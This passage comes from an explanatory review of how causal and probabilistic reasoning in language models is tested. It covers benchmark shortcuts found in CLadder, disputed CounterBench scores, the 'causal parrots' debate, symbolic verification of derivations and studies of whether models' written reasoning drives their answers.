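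A model that treats the technician's action as an observation also passes, since 0.337, 0.602, 0.120 and 0.667 are consistent with one another. To catch this error, the tester needs an identity that relates observations to interventions. In this network, forcing the light on can't affect the fault, so P(F | do(E = 1)) must equal P(F). If a model gives 0.337 for the first and 0.1 for the second, its answers are inconsistent. The tester needs the causal diagram for this check, but not the network's probabilities. The battery problem used the same kind of check, comparing each answer about an intervention with the result of applying the back-door formula to the model's own figures.

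Potash's table shows the difference between coherence and accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were 0.08 away from its own weighted averages but 0.34 away from the truth. Part of the 0.34 error may be unavoidable, because the official answers to the verbal problems depend on the hidden number behind a word like "usually", and a reasonable reader could pick a different number.

An incoherent model, however, always has room to improve. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of answers, some coherent set is closer to the truth. Incoherent answers can still be sincere. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which applies a similar averaging test to the beliefs behind models' decisions, points out that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fit together.

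### Supplying the numbers or leaving them out

Dettki and colleagues argue for leaving the probabilities out. They think a fully specified question mainly tests whether a model can apply statistical rules, and shows less about what the model assumes when it isn't given the priors or the strengths of the causes. Underspecified questions are also easier to give to people, who don't need training in statistics to answer them.

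The drawback is that the table of mistakes no longer works. If a model assigns a fault a probability of 0.2 given the light and a test, it could be reasoning correctly from unusual assumptions or badly from sensible ones. The comparison of models with the 48 students had this problem.

Fully specified questions are better for finding out which kind of inference a model gets wrong, because the tester can calculate the wrong answers in advance only for these. But a perfect score on them doesn't show that a model would choose sensible numbers for a real machine. A model that applies Bayes' rule correctly but assumes that half of all machines are faulty will still raise far too many alarms.

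A tester can get at both by asking the model for its own numbers. The text would describe the light without any probabilities, and separate questions would ask how common faults are and how often the light comes on in each situation. Suppose the model says that 5% of machines have a fault, and that during a test the light comes on 99% of the time with a fault and 90% of the time without one. Its probability of a fault, given the light and a test, then has to be

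(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.055

If the model answers 0.055, its inference is sound, though its 5% guess at the fault rate may not be reasonable and could be checked against maintenance records. If it answers 0.2, the answer doesn't follow from its own assumptions, whatever the true fault rate is.

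## Shortcuts in the questions: the re-examination of CLadder

A fully specified question shows how a model reasons only if the model can't get the answer right in an easier way. In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues tested whether CLadder, the set of yes-or-no causal questions from 2023, meets that condition. They counted more than 380 papers that cite CLadder and more than 20 other evaluations of language models that use its data.

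The re-examination used CLadder's own program to produce 9,866 new questions, with up to 1,200 of each type. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly when it reasoned first and 81.4% when it didn't. A random forest, a simple statistical program with no built-in information about language or causes, got 87%.

### What a simple program can learn from the questions

A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to a question, such as whether the text contains the word "decrease" or whether the first percentage is larger than the second, and outputs "yes" or "no". The forest outputs the majority answer.

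Clarke and colleagues gave the forest about 40 features, including the length of the text, the first, second and last percentages, a few products and comparisons of these, and the presence of phrases such as "more likely" and "instead of". None of the features describes the causal graph. They trained the forest on nine-tenths of the questions, with their answers, and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every question had been tested once.

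| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, direct answer | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Marginal | 93.8% | 82.8% | 98.9% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
| Explaining away | 92.2% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Back-door adjustment | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
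| Natural direct effect | 81.2% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5% | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| All questions | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

According to Clarke and colleagues, an earlier study found CLadder among the least vulnerable of many benchmarks. That study, *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (2024) by Pacchiardi, Tesic and colleagues, searched for surface features of the language that predict the answers. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.) The two results may be compatible, because the strongest pattern in CLadder is a comparison between two numbers, which a search for predictive words could easily miss. Clarke and colleagues also trained a forest on a general-purpose numerical summary of each text, with the percentages added, and it got only 76%. The forest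 did better with features that someone had picked after studying the questions.

Some of the open models' scores suggest an even simpler pattern. Qwen2.5-3B got 15.4% of the explaining-away questions right, far below chance, so a model that always gave the opposite answer would have got 84.6%. Qwen may have the direction of explaining away backwards, or one answer may be correct much more often than the other and Qwen may usually give the less common one. Counting the yeses and noes in the answer key for each question type would show which explanation is right.

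### Comparing the first two percentages

Many of CLadder's questions about treatment effects give the probability of an outcome without some action and then with it, and ask whether the action would make the outcome more likely. Clarke and colleagues found that comparing these first two percentages, and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", gives the right answer almost every time. Some of the questions contain up to seven percentages, but the other five can be ignored. The same comparison works for the effect of treatment on the treated.

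Confounding should make this comparison fail, as the treatment example from the section on interventions shows. Suppose the text begins with the overall recovery rates, 72% without treatment and 58% with it, and then gives the rates for severe and mild cases. The comparison gives "no, treatment doesn't help", but the right answer is "yes", because treating everybody would raise recovery from 60% to 70%. If the text began with the severe cases, at 40% without treatment and 50% with it, the shortcut would give the right answer.

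In the second version of that story, the other variable is a complication that the treatment causes. Every percentage in the table stays the same, but the right answer becomes "no". A model that uses only the percentages must give both versions the same answer, so it will get one of them wrong.

It isn't an accident that CLadder has few questions like these. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, built a question generator and found that 57.9% of its questions about interventions and counterfactuals could be answered with a calculation from a lower level of Pearl's ladder. They call such questions "causally naive". To test a question about an intervention, they delete every arrow that leaves the treatment and check whether the treatment and the outcome are then d-separated, given any evidence in the question. If they are, observing the treatment and setting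 it give the same answer, so the question is naive. This is true of the question in which a saboteur breaks the machine, because deleting the arrow from fault to light leaves no trail between them. The treatment question isn't naive, because deleting the arrow from treatment to recovery leaves the trail through severity.

When nothing confounds the treatment, comparing the two percentages is the correct calculation, so it isn't necessarily a shortcut. Someone who checks the graph for confounders, finds none and then compares the percentages has reasoned soundly, but on most of CLadder's treatment questions they will get the same score as someone who always compares the percentages without checking.

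Dai and colleagues filtered out many of the naive questions. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, got 97.3% of CLadder's treatment-effect questions right when Clarke and colleagues tested it, but only 44.8% of the corresponding questions from Dai and colleagues. Shortcuts can explain only part of that gap, because Dai and colleagues' questions also use networks of up to ten variables and ask for the size of the effect, which is much harder to guess than "yes" or "no".

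### Answers fixed before the numbers

The collider-bias questions have a different problem. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) gives an example in which elite institutions admit students for talent or for hard work. Among admitted students, the correlation between the two is −0.66, and the question is whether talent affects being hard-working.

The right answer is "no", because admission is a collider and no arrow runs from talent to hard work. But the answer to every such question is "no", whatever the story and the correlation. When the question asks whether talent does *not* affect being hard-working, the answer is always "yes". CLadder's program sets the answer from the wording without using the correlation it prints, so the forest could get every one of these questions right.

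Clarke and colleagues found two other patterns in the program's code. In a graph where two causes share only an effect, setting one cause can't change the other, so the answer to any question about the treatment effect of one on the other is fixed in advance. The program also stores the direction of the effects for each of its 37 stories that use real words. These directions are consistent in the "easy" version of CLadder and reversed in the "hard" version. Someone who knows the version and recognises the story can therefore often answer without reading the percentages.

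GPT-5.5's high scores don't seem to depend on everyday knowledge about the stories, at least when it reasons. It scored 94.2% on the original easy version, 94.5% on the hard one, 94.1% on questions with invented or unrelated variables and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense. Clarke and colleagues ran this comparison only to check that their new questions were as hard as the old ones. Vamosi and Forkert found a similar pattern for Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, which scored 85.0% on ordinary stories, 83.1% on nonsense ones and 84.7% on ones that contradict common sense.

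### Deleting what the answer depends on

Clarke and colleagues next deleted information that a sound reasoner should need. Every CLadder question begins with background conditions and a description of the causal graph. Removing either or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

They conclude that the models largely ignore the graph. The models may instead be reconstructing it from CLadder's text, which includes the probabilities that the correct formula needs. If severity is a confounder, the text has to list a recovery rate for each combination of treatment and severity, whereas without a confounder it needs only one rate with treatment and one without. A model that reads the percentages carefully can therefore work out the formula without the graph. This is still a fault in the questions, because a test of causal reasoning shouldn't make the graph redundant.

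Everyday knowledge may help here too, even though GPT-5.5 doesn't need it when the question is complete. Most readers would assume that an illness is severe before doctors treat it, even if the text doesn't say so. Clarke and colleagues didn't include invented words in their new questions. Repeating the deletions with words like "zory" would remove this help, but the list of percentages would still reveal the formula.

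In their harsher deletions, Clarke and colleagues removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, because the text no longer contained enough information to calculate the answer, but accuracy stayed 11 to 21 percentage points above that.

However, 50% is too low a baseline when one number remains. Suppose the text states that 90% of treated patients recover but omits the rate for untreated patients. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the missing rate is lower than 90% with probability 0.9, so "yes, treatment helps" is probably the correct answer. Always choosing the more probable answer would be right 75% of the time on average, without using any shortcut. CLadder's percentages aren't spread so evenly and its other question types work differently, so 75% isn't the right baseline either. But scores of 61% to 71% look less suspicious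 compared with 75% than with 50%.

That argument fails when all the numbers are gone. The 432 collider questions can still be answered from the graph, but they would lift the overall score by only about two points. Most of the rest could come from the stories. Without figures, someone who has to say whether smoking makes lung disease more likely will sensibly answer "yes". The experiment can't distinguish such a guess from a pattern the model learned from CLadder.

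Deleting even a single token could greatly change GPT-5.2's accuracy. Clarke and colleagues gave the model a set of marginal questions, which ask how likely something is overall. They ran each question 100 times as written and 100 times with each token deleted in turn. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working" it was wrong almost every time. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant words raised this to almost 100%.

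A model that was calculating the answer would be unlikely to behave like this, but GPT-5.2 probably wasn't reasoning before it answered, since Clarke and colleagues label their reasoning runs and this one has no such label. On marginal questions as a whole, GPT-5.2 got 74.9% right without reasoning and 99.1% with it. A marginal probability needs several multiplications and a sum, as the table for the warning light did, and a model that has to answer at once may well make a fragile guess instead. Repeating the deletions with reasoning switched on would be a much better test of the claim that matters now.

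### Whether the models have seen CLadder

Clarke and colleagues think models learned these patterns from CLadder itself. Its questions have been public since 2023, and people have copied them into many other collections. In their tests, accuracy rose steadily with the models' release dates, from slightly above guessing to over 90%. They also cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked to. Vamosi and Forkert acknowledge that CLadder may have been in the training data of the two models they tested.

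To test the effect of such exposure, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that had probably not seen CLadder. The models initially scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 questions with answers, and above 94% after 16,000. The training rewarded only the final answer, so the models learned to give it without written working. They improved at about the same rate, although the largest has roughly ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign of simple patterns.

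So exposure could produce scores like GPT-5.5's, but it is much harder to show that it did. The rise in scores over time is weak evidence of this, because newer models are better at nearly everything. GPT-5.5 also did no better on the published questions than on the new ones, so memorising individual questions can't have helped it much, though it may still have learned patterns that both sets share.

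One of Clarke and colleagues' own results counts against exposure, at least for the treatment questions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 98.5% of the treatment-effect questions right, more than GPT-5.5 did when answering directly. That version came out about half a year before the CLadder paper, so it can hardly have learned this from CLadder. Models seem to compare the two percentages without being taught to, either because they correctly recognize that nothing confounds the treatment or because comparing them is the obvious thing to do.

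The same doubt applies to work that deliberately trains models on causal questions. Clarke and colleagues say that *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), by Junqi Chen, Sirui Chen and Lu, reports large gains from training on artificial causal problems but doesn't examine whether the models learned to reason or to use shortcuts. Dai and colleagues criticise one such training set, CauGym, because its questions come from nearly the same process as an existing benchmark. They found that models trained this way tend to do well on that benchmark and less well elsewhere.

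The re-examination's own training set has 18 types of question, includes versions written as computer code, and limits the share of naive questions. Training three open models on it raised their average score on new questions from the same generator by 22.9 points. On seven outside benchmarks, the trained models did 8.1% better on average than models trained on CauGym or on a set adapted from CLadder. Success on questions from other generators is better evidence of a general skill than success on questions from the same one, although generators that follow the same textbook may share some patterns.

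### What reasoning adds

Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 76.3% to 91.7%, GPT-5.5's from 81.4% to 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 84.4% to 93.5%. This suggests that the high scores did not come from surface patterns. The fine-tuned models applied such patterns instantly, so a model relying on them should gain little from reasoning.

The deterministic counterfactuals, in which fixed rules link the variables, are the clearest case. The forest's features are useless here, and it scored 48.6%, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% with reasoning.

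The published scores also imply a minimum for how many of the forest's failures GPT-5.5 answered correctly, though Clarke and colleagues don't calculate it. Of the 960 deterministic counterfactuals, the forest got about 493 wrong and GPT-5.5 with reasoning got about 58 wrong. Even if the forest also missed all 58, GPT-5.5 got about 435 of the forest's 493 failures right. Adding up the minimums for each question type gives at least 914 of the forest's 1,302 failures, or 70%. A model that relied only on the forest's patterns would get none of these right, and one that guessed would get half. When GPT-5.5 answered directly, the minimum is only about 22%, so those answers could rest largely on the forest's patterns.

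This doesn't rule out subtler patterns that the forest missed, but it means we can't measure how much reasoning took place by simply subtracting the forest's 87% from GPT-5.5's 94.7%.

A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should answer every collider question correctly, because these questions have the simplest pattern. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 94.5% on them, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 58.6%. Those two evidently hadn't learned the shortcut, and they also hadn't shown that they understood colliders, since a sound reasoner would get these questions right too.

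The wording may partly explain the errors. Someone who knows that talent has no effect on hard work might answer "Does talent not affect being hard-working?" with "No", meaning "No, it doesn't". CLadder counts that as wrong. A model that also answers "No" to "Does talent affect being hard-working?" will get half of these questions right if the two forms are equally common. Three of the models that answered directly scored exactly 50.0%. Splitting the scores by wording would show whether this happened.

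Clarke and colleagues' data give another reason to doubt the answer key. On questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, the forest scored 99.0%, while the three reasoning models scored 88.3%, 88.6% and 88.6%. The models may be making the same mistake, or they may have good reasons to disagree with the key on the same questions. Dai and colleagues judge that a significant share of CLadder's questions are ambiguous or leave out something necessary. Three trained graduate students who answered 100 CLadder questions for an earlier study scored 94.8%, so GPT-5.5 may already be close to the highest score possible through careful reasoning.

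Clarke and colleagues have therefore shown only that a high score on CLadder isn't enough to establish causal reasoning. They also argue that the best models' scores most likely come from surface patterns learned from CLadder's data. That is plausible for some direct answers, but it fits poorly with the results when models reason before answering.

### The CounterBench puzzle

Finally, Clarke and colleagues argue that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to a similar test. *CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, contains 1,200 counterfactual questions that use formal rules and abstract variable names, so that everyday knowledge can't help. Clarke and colleagues gave these questions to nine commercial set-ups and four open models. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%, and all the scores fell between 48.6% and 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

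*The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports very different scores on CounterBench: 83.6% for GPT-5.5, 85.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 80.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, and between 76.7% and 80.0% for three other models. The 33-point difference for GPT-5.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

The prompt is the most likely reason the scores are so close to 50%. Clarke and colleagues call it a "one-word prompt", which presumably means that the model had to reply with just "yes" or "no". A model that isn't reasoning then can't write out any working, so a score near 50% on chains of formal rules would be unsurprising. But the prompt shouldn't have stopped the two reasoning set-ups, which can work through a problem before they reply. A mistake in reading the replies, or a model that gave nearly every question the same answer, could also produce scores this close to 50%.

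*The Illusion of What If* also has gaps. Its appendix doesn't give the prompt or the number of CounterBench questions used, and four of its six scores couldn't result from marking each of the 1,200 questions right or wrong. Those four scores probably cover only a subset of the questions or leave out some replies. The CounterBench preprint dates from early 2025, so the models tested may have seen its questions in training.

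Clarke and colleagues don't report checking CounterBench's answer key. Dai and colleagues come closest to an audit, and they rate the benchmark's questions as solvable but ambiguously worded. The key is unlikely to be thoroughly scrambled, though, because the random forest scored 79.1% and the four fine-tuned models scored between 59.2% and 71.5%.

Those successes are a problem for the argument about exposure. Fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder questions raised the models' CounterBench scores well above their earlier 50% or so. If commercial models had absorbed CLadder's patterns in the same way, they should have done better than chance on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues accept that the commercial models don't seem to use the same features as the forest and the fine-tuned models. This weakens their case, because the forest and the fine-tuned models are their main evidence for what exposure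 does.

Clarke and colleagues also don't specify which questions they trained the forest on before testing it on CounterBench. They write that it "transfers", which suggests they trained it on CLadder. If so, the two benchmarks share surface patterns, and CounterBench can't serve as an independent check. If they trained it on part of CounterBench instead, its score shows that CounterBench has shortcuts of its own. CounterBench needs the same scrutiny as CLadder in either case.

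GPT-5.2 avoided nearly all the traps in Chang and Geng's separately written scenarios, which suggests that at least some of the ability does carry over.

### Better tests

Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generator secret so that nobody can train on its patterns, even by accident. Organisers of competitions for statistical methods have done this with some success. But outsiders then can't look for faults in the generator. Clarke and colleagues found the fixed collider answers by reading CLadder's code, which they couldn't have done if it had been secret.

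They also suggest training a simple model on the public data and always reporting its score, which would have been a useful warning in 2023. The simple model is even more useful for choosing questions, because a tester can separately report a language model's score on the questions the simple model gets wrong. For CLadder, that would be about 1,300 questions. Somebody would have to check them by hand first, since faulty questions are likely to be overrepresented among them.

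Changing the questions helps only if it breaks the pattern that a shortcut relies on. *RE-IMAGINE* turns existing questions, including CLadder's, into computer code, alters the code and translates the result back into English. One alteration replaces the numbers, which defeats a model that has memorised the answer, but comparing the first two percentages would still work as well as before. Another adds a final sentence that overrides something stated earlier, so a model that stops after two percentages can go wrong. All the GPT, Llama and Phi models tested did worse on the altered questions, although extra steps would make these questions harder for a sound reasoner too.

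The most direct control is a question that lacks information needed to answer it. It would test whether a model can identify when no conclusion can be drawn, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* found missing from CLadder. A tester could remove that information from a complete question, add "can't be determined" as a third option, and give credit only if the model answers the complete question correctly and chooses the third option for the incomplete one. A model that only compares two percentages will probably answer both versions with equal confidence.

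The tester has to make sure that the incomplete question really is unanswerable. In the treatment example, deleting the share of severe cases isn't enough, because treatment raises recovery by ten points in both groups and must therefore help overall. Deleting the recovery rate of untreated severe cases looks more promising. If this rate is r, the effect of treatment is

0.5 × (0.5 − r) + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.3 − 0.5r

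which is positive if r is below 60% and negative if it is above. But the text may also state that 72% of untreated patients recovered and that a fifth of them were severe cases. Together with the 80% recovery rate for untreated mild cases, this gives r = 40%, and the question has an answer again. The 72% has to go as well.

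## What would count as sound reasoning and not pattern matching

When the warning light is on and a test is running, the probability of a fault is 0.120. Somebody who says that a model "reasons correctly" because it gives this answer could mean any of three things:

- The answer claim: the model's answers match the rules of probability and causation over a wide range of new cases.
- The working claim: the steps that the model writes down are valid, and its answer comes from them.
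- The internal claim: the computation inside the model represents the causal structure and uses it to produce the answer.

None of these claims guarantees the others. A model that answers without showing its working can get every answer right, but this doesn't support the claim about its working. A model can also set up Bayes' rule correctly and get the final division wrong. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that models can encode the direction of causation internally but fail to express it in their yes-or-no answers.

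The claims also need different evidence. Scores on new questions test the answer claim, and the test is stronger when those questions have less in common with the old ones. Testing the working claim requires checking both the steps and whether the answer depends on them. The internal claim requires experiments on the model's activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer.

### The causal parrots argument

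The best-known argument for doubting right answers comes from Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*. It has five steps.

1. Language models learn from text. They don't measure anything or run experiments.
2. Observations alone don't determine what an intervention would do, as Bareinboim and colleagues proved. More data of the same kind shouldn't help.
3. Text, however, contains statements of causal facts. Scientists can work out from measurements that altitude affects temperature, but Wikipedia also says so. For a model, that sentence is one more observation, yet it answers a question about an intervention.
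4. A model can therefore learn which causal statements go with which questions, just as it learns other correlations between words.
5. So when a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the training data contained the fact and repeating it minimised the training error.

The fifth step is a conjecture, as Zečević and colleagues say. It would explain why models answer some causal questions correctly and others incorrectly, since texts contain false statements as well as true ones.

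They make the third step exact by defining a "meta" causal model, whose ordinary observations include the answers to questions about interventions in another model. Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel prizes. Suppose a country is rich with probability 1/2. It eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and a coin lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and a second coin lands heads. The probability of many laureates is then 1/4. Seeing that the country eats a lot of chocolate raises this probability to 1/2, but making the country eat more leaves it at 1/4. Someone who reads a description of this causal graph can answer the question about the intervention without an experiment.

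But the reader still has to infer that the 1/4 holds because no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates. A model that can do the same with graphs it has never seen is doing what the benchmarks are meant to test. The first four steps explain how a model could know about altitude and temperature without understanding either, but only the conjecture rules out that it can also work with a new graph.

According to Zečević and colleagues, proving that models recite causal facts from their training data would require identifying the sources of those facts in the data, showing that reciting them minimises the training error, and showing that models do recite them. They think the first two steps are infeasible or close to it, and test only the third. Their results can't settle much, because the conjecture fits almost any score. A model may simply have memorised the facts it gets right and not the ones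 it gets wrong.

### Questions with nothing to recall

A natural objection is that a model can't have memorized the answers to some questions. No text gives the probability of a fault in this particular machine, and a benchmark can use invented variables and numbers. The theorem in the second step doesn't prevent a model from answering such questions either, because they supply the diagram that observations lack.

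In some of their questions, Zečević and colleagues put invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong" into short causal chains, without numbers, and asked whether the first thing causes the last. GPT-4 got all six of these right. It made two mistakes in the whole set of 15, both on chains that included real concepts such as rising sea levels, where outside knowledge could mislead it. A model that only repeated patterns from its training text should do better on the familiar topics.

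Another of their results supports the same conclusion. They asked GPT-4 about pairs of variables from a textbook network in which an earthquake or a burglary sets off an alarm, and John or Mary then calls. GPT-4 replied that it had no information about who John and Mary were, whereas somebody reciting the textbook would have supplied the network's arrows. Similarly, *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small test with neuron diagrams, the abstract drawings of firing cells that philosophers use to argue about causation. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 20 of 25 questions about interventions in these diagrams.

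Defenders of the parrot view have a good reply, which is that a model can learn the form of a question as well as its content. The comparison of the first two percentages in CLadder works just as well for "zory" as for smoking. Zečević and colleagues extend their conjecture in this way to fine-tuned models, which they expect to pick up correlations from the fine-tuning data. They also discount right answers that follow worked examples in the prompt, because the model may only be mirroring the steps it was shown. (They add that children sometimes do sums in the same mechanical way.)

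The more recent *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes a similar but stronger argument. It holds that models produce an imitation of human reasoning, which becomes more convincing as they improve. On this view, a special component for inferring explanations in a future model would only confirm that current models lack one, and no right answer could count as evidence of reasoning. This amounts to denying the internal claim, which only evidence from inside the models can settle.

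### When a pattern is general enough

Applying Bayes' rule to a question means following a pattern of finding certain numbers, multiplying some of them, and dividing. So learning a pattern doesn't obviously rule out reasoning.

The warning-light network needs six probabilities. If each is a whole percentage from 1 to 99, there are 99⁶ possible machines, or nearly a trillion. A model could memorise the answers for some of them. To get all of them right, it needs a procedure that gives the same results as Bayes' rule, and it is reasonable to call that procedure inference. Comparing the first two percentages also produces an answer for every machine, but many of those answers are wrong. Bayes' rule depends on what the numbers mean, so it still works on questions from a different generator.

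Minimising the training error, which is the conjecture's criterion, can lead to inference. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) set out the relevant theorem in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. If a model is trained with the usual next-token loss on tasks that each have a hidden feature, the predictions with the lowest average loss are the exact Bayesian ones. So when every training problem is new, a model can minimise its error by applying Bayes' rule but not by reciting old answers.

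The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real network will learn this solution, so Agarwal and colleagues tested whether small transformers (about 2.7 million parameters) would. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. In one task, a secret code pairs 20 symbols with 20 others, and the network receives some of the pairs before predicting the next. After 15 pairs, the correct prediction assigns a 20% probability to each of the five unused symbols. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes and the training set had 100,000, so the networks could not succeed by memorising them. Their predictions had an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0008 from the exact answer.

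The other main task is harder to dismiss as a simple trick than spreading the probability evenly over whatever is left. In it, a hidden state changed from step to step with certain probabilities and produced a symbol each time. Each sequence came with new probabilities, and the network had to update its estimate of the hidden state at every step. Its average divergence was 0.0001.

Somebody deciding whether to rely on a model's probabilities can leave open whether following a rule, however general, counts as understanding. Some people will still feel that it doesn't. Zečević and colleagues compare their argument to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which somebody who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Searle grants that the answers are right, and argues that the person can give them without understanding Chinese.

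We need to distinguish a pattern that covers all new cases from one that covers only the cases anyone has tried, but testers can only observe the second. This is the practical reason to examine a model's working and internals, which may give some idea of how it will behave on questions nobody has asked yet.

### Changing the problem and recomputing the answer

*RE-IMAGINE* widens the range of cases by altering existing problems and recomputing the answers. Its milder alterations change values or add irrelevant information, and its harder ones revise an earlier statement in the problem.

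The harder alteration to CLadder overwrote one probability, and accuracy fell by about 20%. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems because the prompt told the models to answer only "yes" or "no", which left most of them no room to work through the problem. The researchers also dropped the back-door and collider questions and didn't change any causal graph.

Their printed example shows another problem. It asks whether a husband has a positive effect on an alarm clock ringing, disregarding his effect through his wife. The original figures give

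0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.323

The added sentence changes the 0.08 to 0.25, and the effect becomes 0.278. The answer is "yes" before and after the change, so a model that ignored the new sentence would still be marked right. If many of the altered questions are like this, the drop may be much larger than 20% on the questions whose answer changes.

The results on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, are more informative. Some of these alterations did change the structure, for example by making one quantity depend on a new one. Accuracy was lower on altered problems even when the number of steps was the same. Heavily altered problems with three steps were harder for the models than original ones with seven, so extra length can't be the whole explanation. But most models improved significantly when the prompt included solved examples of both original and altered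 problems, so part of the drop came from the unfamiliar format rather than a missing ability. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may not show drops of this size.

An alteration that tests causal reasoning would reverse an arrow and keep every number the same. The two versions of the treatment story, one with severity and one with a complication, differ in this way. A model that answers both versions correctly in many such pairs must be using the direction of the arrows.

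### Checking the derivation

A derivation can be right even if it looks different from the official one. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DoVerifier, a program that recognises such derivations. It uses the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do". The earlier examples illustrate all three rules.

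| Rule | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop an observation | It is irrelevant given everything else in the expression | P(fault \| light on, report of light on) = P(fault \| light on) |
| Swap doing for seeing | No back-door path connects the action and the outcome | P(light on \| do(fault)) = P(light on \| fault) |
| Drop an action | It has no effect on the outcome | P(fault \| do(light on)) = P(fault) |

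DoVerifier starts from the model's expression and tries every permitted rewriting, then does the same with each result, until it reaches the official expression or runs out of steps. Each rule is valid for the given graph, so a chain of rewritings that reaches the official expression is a proof that the two expressions are equal.

He and colleagues ran it on CLadder answers from four small open models and compared it with exact matching and with GPT-4o as a judge. The figures are the share of expressions each method accepted.

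| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

Exact matching missed more than a third of Mistral's correct expressions. The language-model judge did worse, because it rejected even answers identical to the official ones. For the last two models, these rejected answers must have made up at least 22% of all answers. He et al. suspect that the graph in the judge's prompt interfered with its grading. Whether or not that is the cause, using one language model to grade another's causal reasoning looks risky when a proof is available.

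A proof of this kind still supports only part of the working claim. DoVerifier checks a model's final expression, not the steps that led to it or the arithmetic. The graph may also come from the model. If that graph omits the effect of severity on treatment, it has no back-door path, and the rules allow the model to replace "do" with an ordinary observation. The model would then get 0.58 by a derivation that is valid for the wrong graph. DoVerifier's language, as He and colleagues define it, also contains only single conditional probabilities, so it seems unable to express the weighted sum in the back-door formula.

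They also told the models which problems the program had flagged, without revealing the official answer. The share of correct expressions rose from 73% to 93% for Llama 3.1 8B, and by 3 to 8 points for the other models. Some of this gain may come simply from asking the models again, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether the working drives the answer

Correct written steps are poor evidence of how a model reasons if the model didn't use them to reach its answer. The large gains from written working in CLadder and the protein worlds show that writing something helps, but not that the answer depends on the content of the steps.

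Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested this by planting a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and letting the model continue. They tested 12 open reasoning models on a benchmark of 7,186 problems from areas such as mathematics, code, logic and law. They call an output faithful if it meets two conditions. First, the reasoning and the answer must agree, with any change of position explained, both with and without the planted argument. Second, the planted argument must change either the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its answer.

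By this definition, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged by model from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and was lowest on code (24%) and mathematics (28%) tasks. Faithfulness was not significantly related to accuracy once Han and colleagues controlled for model and task. In two model families, faithfulness fell by 10 to 14 points when developers followed ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards correct final answers.

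None of the tasks is about causal or probabilistic inference, but the warning light example shows how the definition would apply to it. Suppose a model normally answers that the probability of a fault given the light is 0.337, but its reasoning now begins with the claim that this probability equals the probability of the light given a fault, which is 0.916.

| How the model continues | Answer | Faithful by the formula? |
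|---|---|---|
| Accepts the mistake | 0.916 | Yes |
| Ignores the mistake and calculates correctly | 0.337 | No |
| Points out the mistake and calculates correctly | 0.337 | No |

Under Han and colleagues' formula as written, the model in the third row fails when it explains the error and returns to its original answer, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. Most people would call that the best response of the three, so the 49.7% probably overstates how often the models' working is misleading. Han and colleagues also find that the most common failure is inconsistency, which includes silently correcting the planted mistake. That is a real problem for anyone who reads the working to find out where an answer came from, but less of one for someone who only needs the answer.

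### Looking inside

Researchers who study the internal claim usually begin with a probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's activations. If a probe can recover the probability of a fault, the activations contain that information. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) used probes to show how language models represent their current estimate of a distribution, such as the mean and spread of a bell curve, after seeing data from it.

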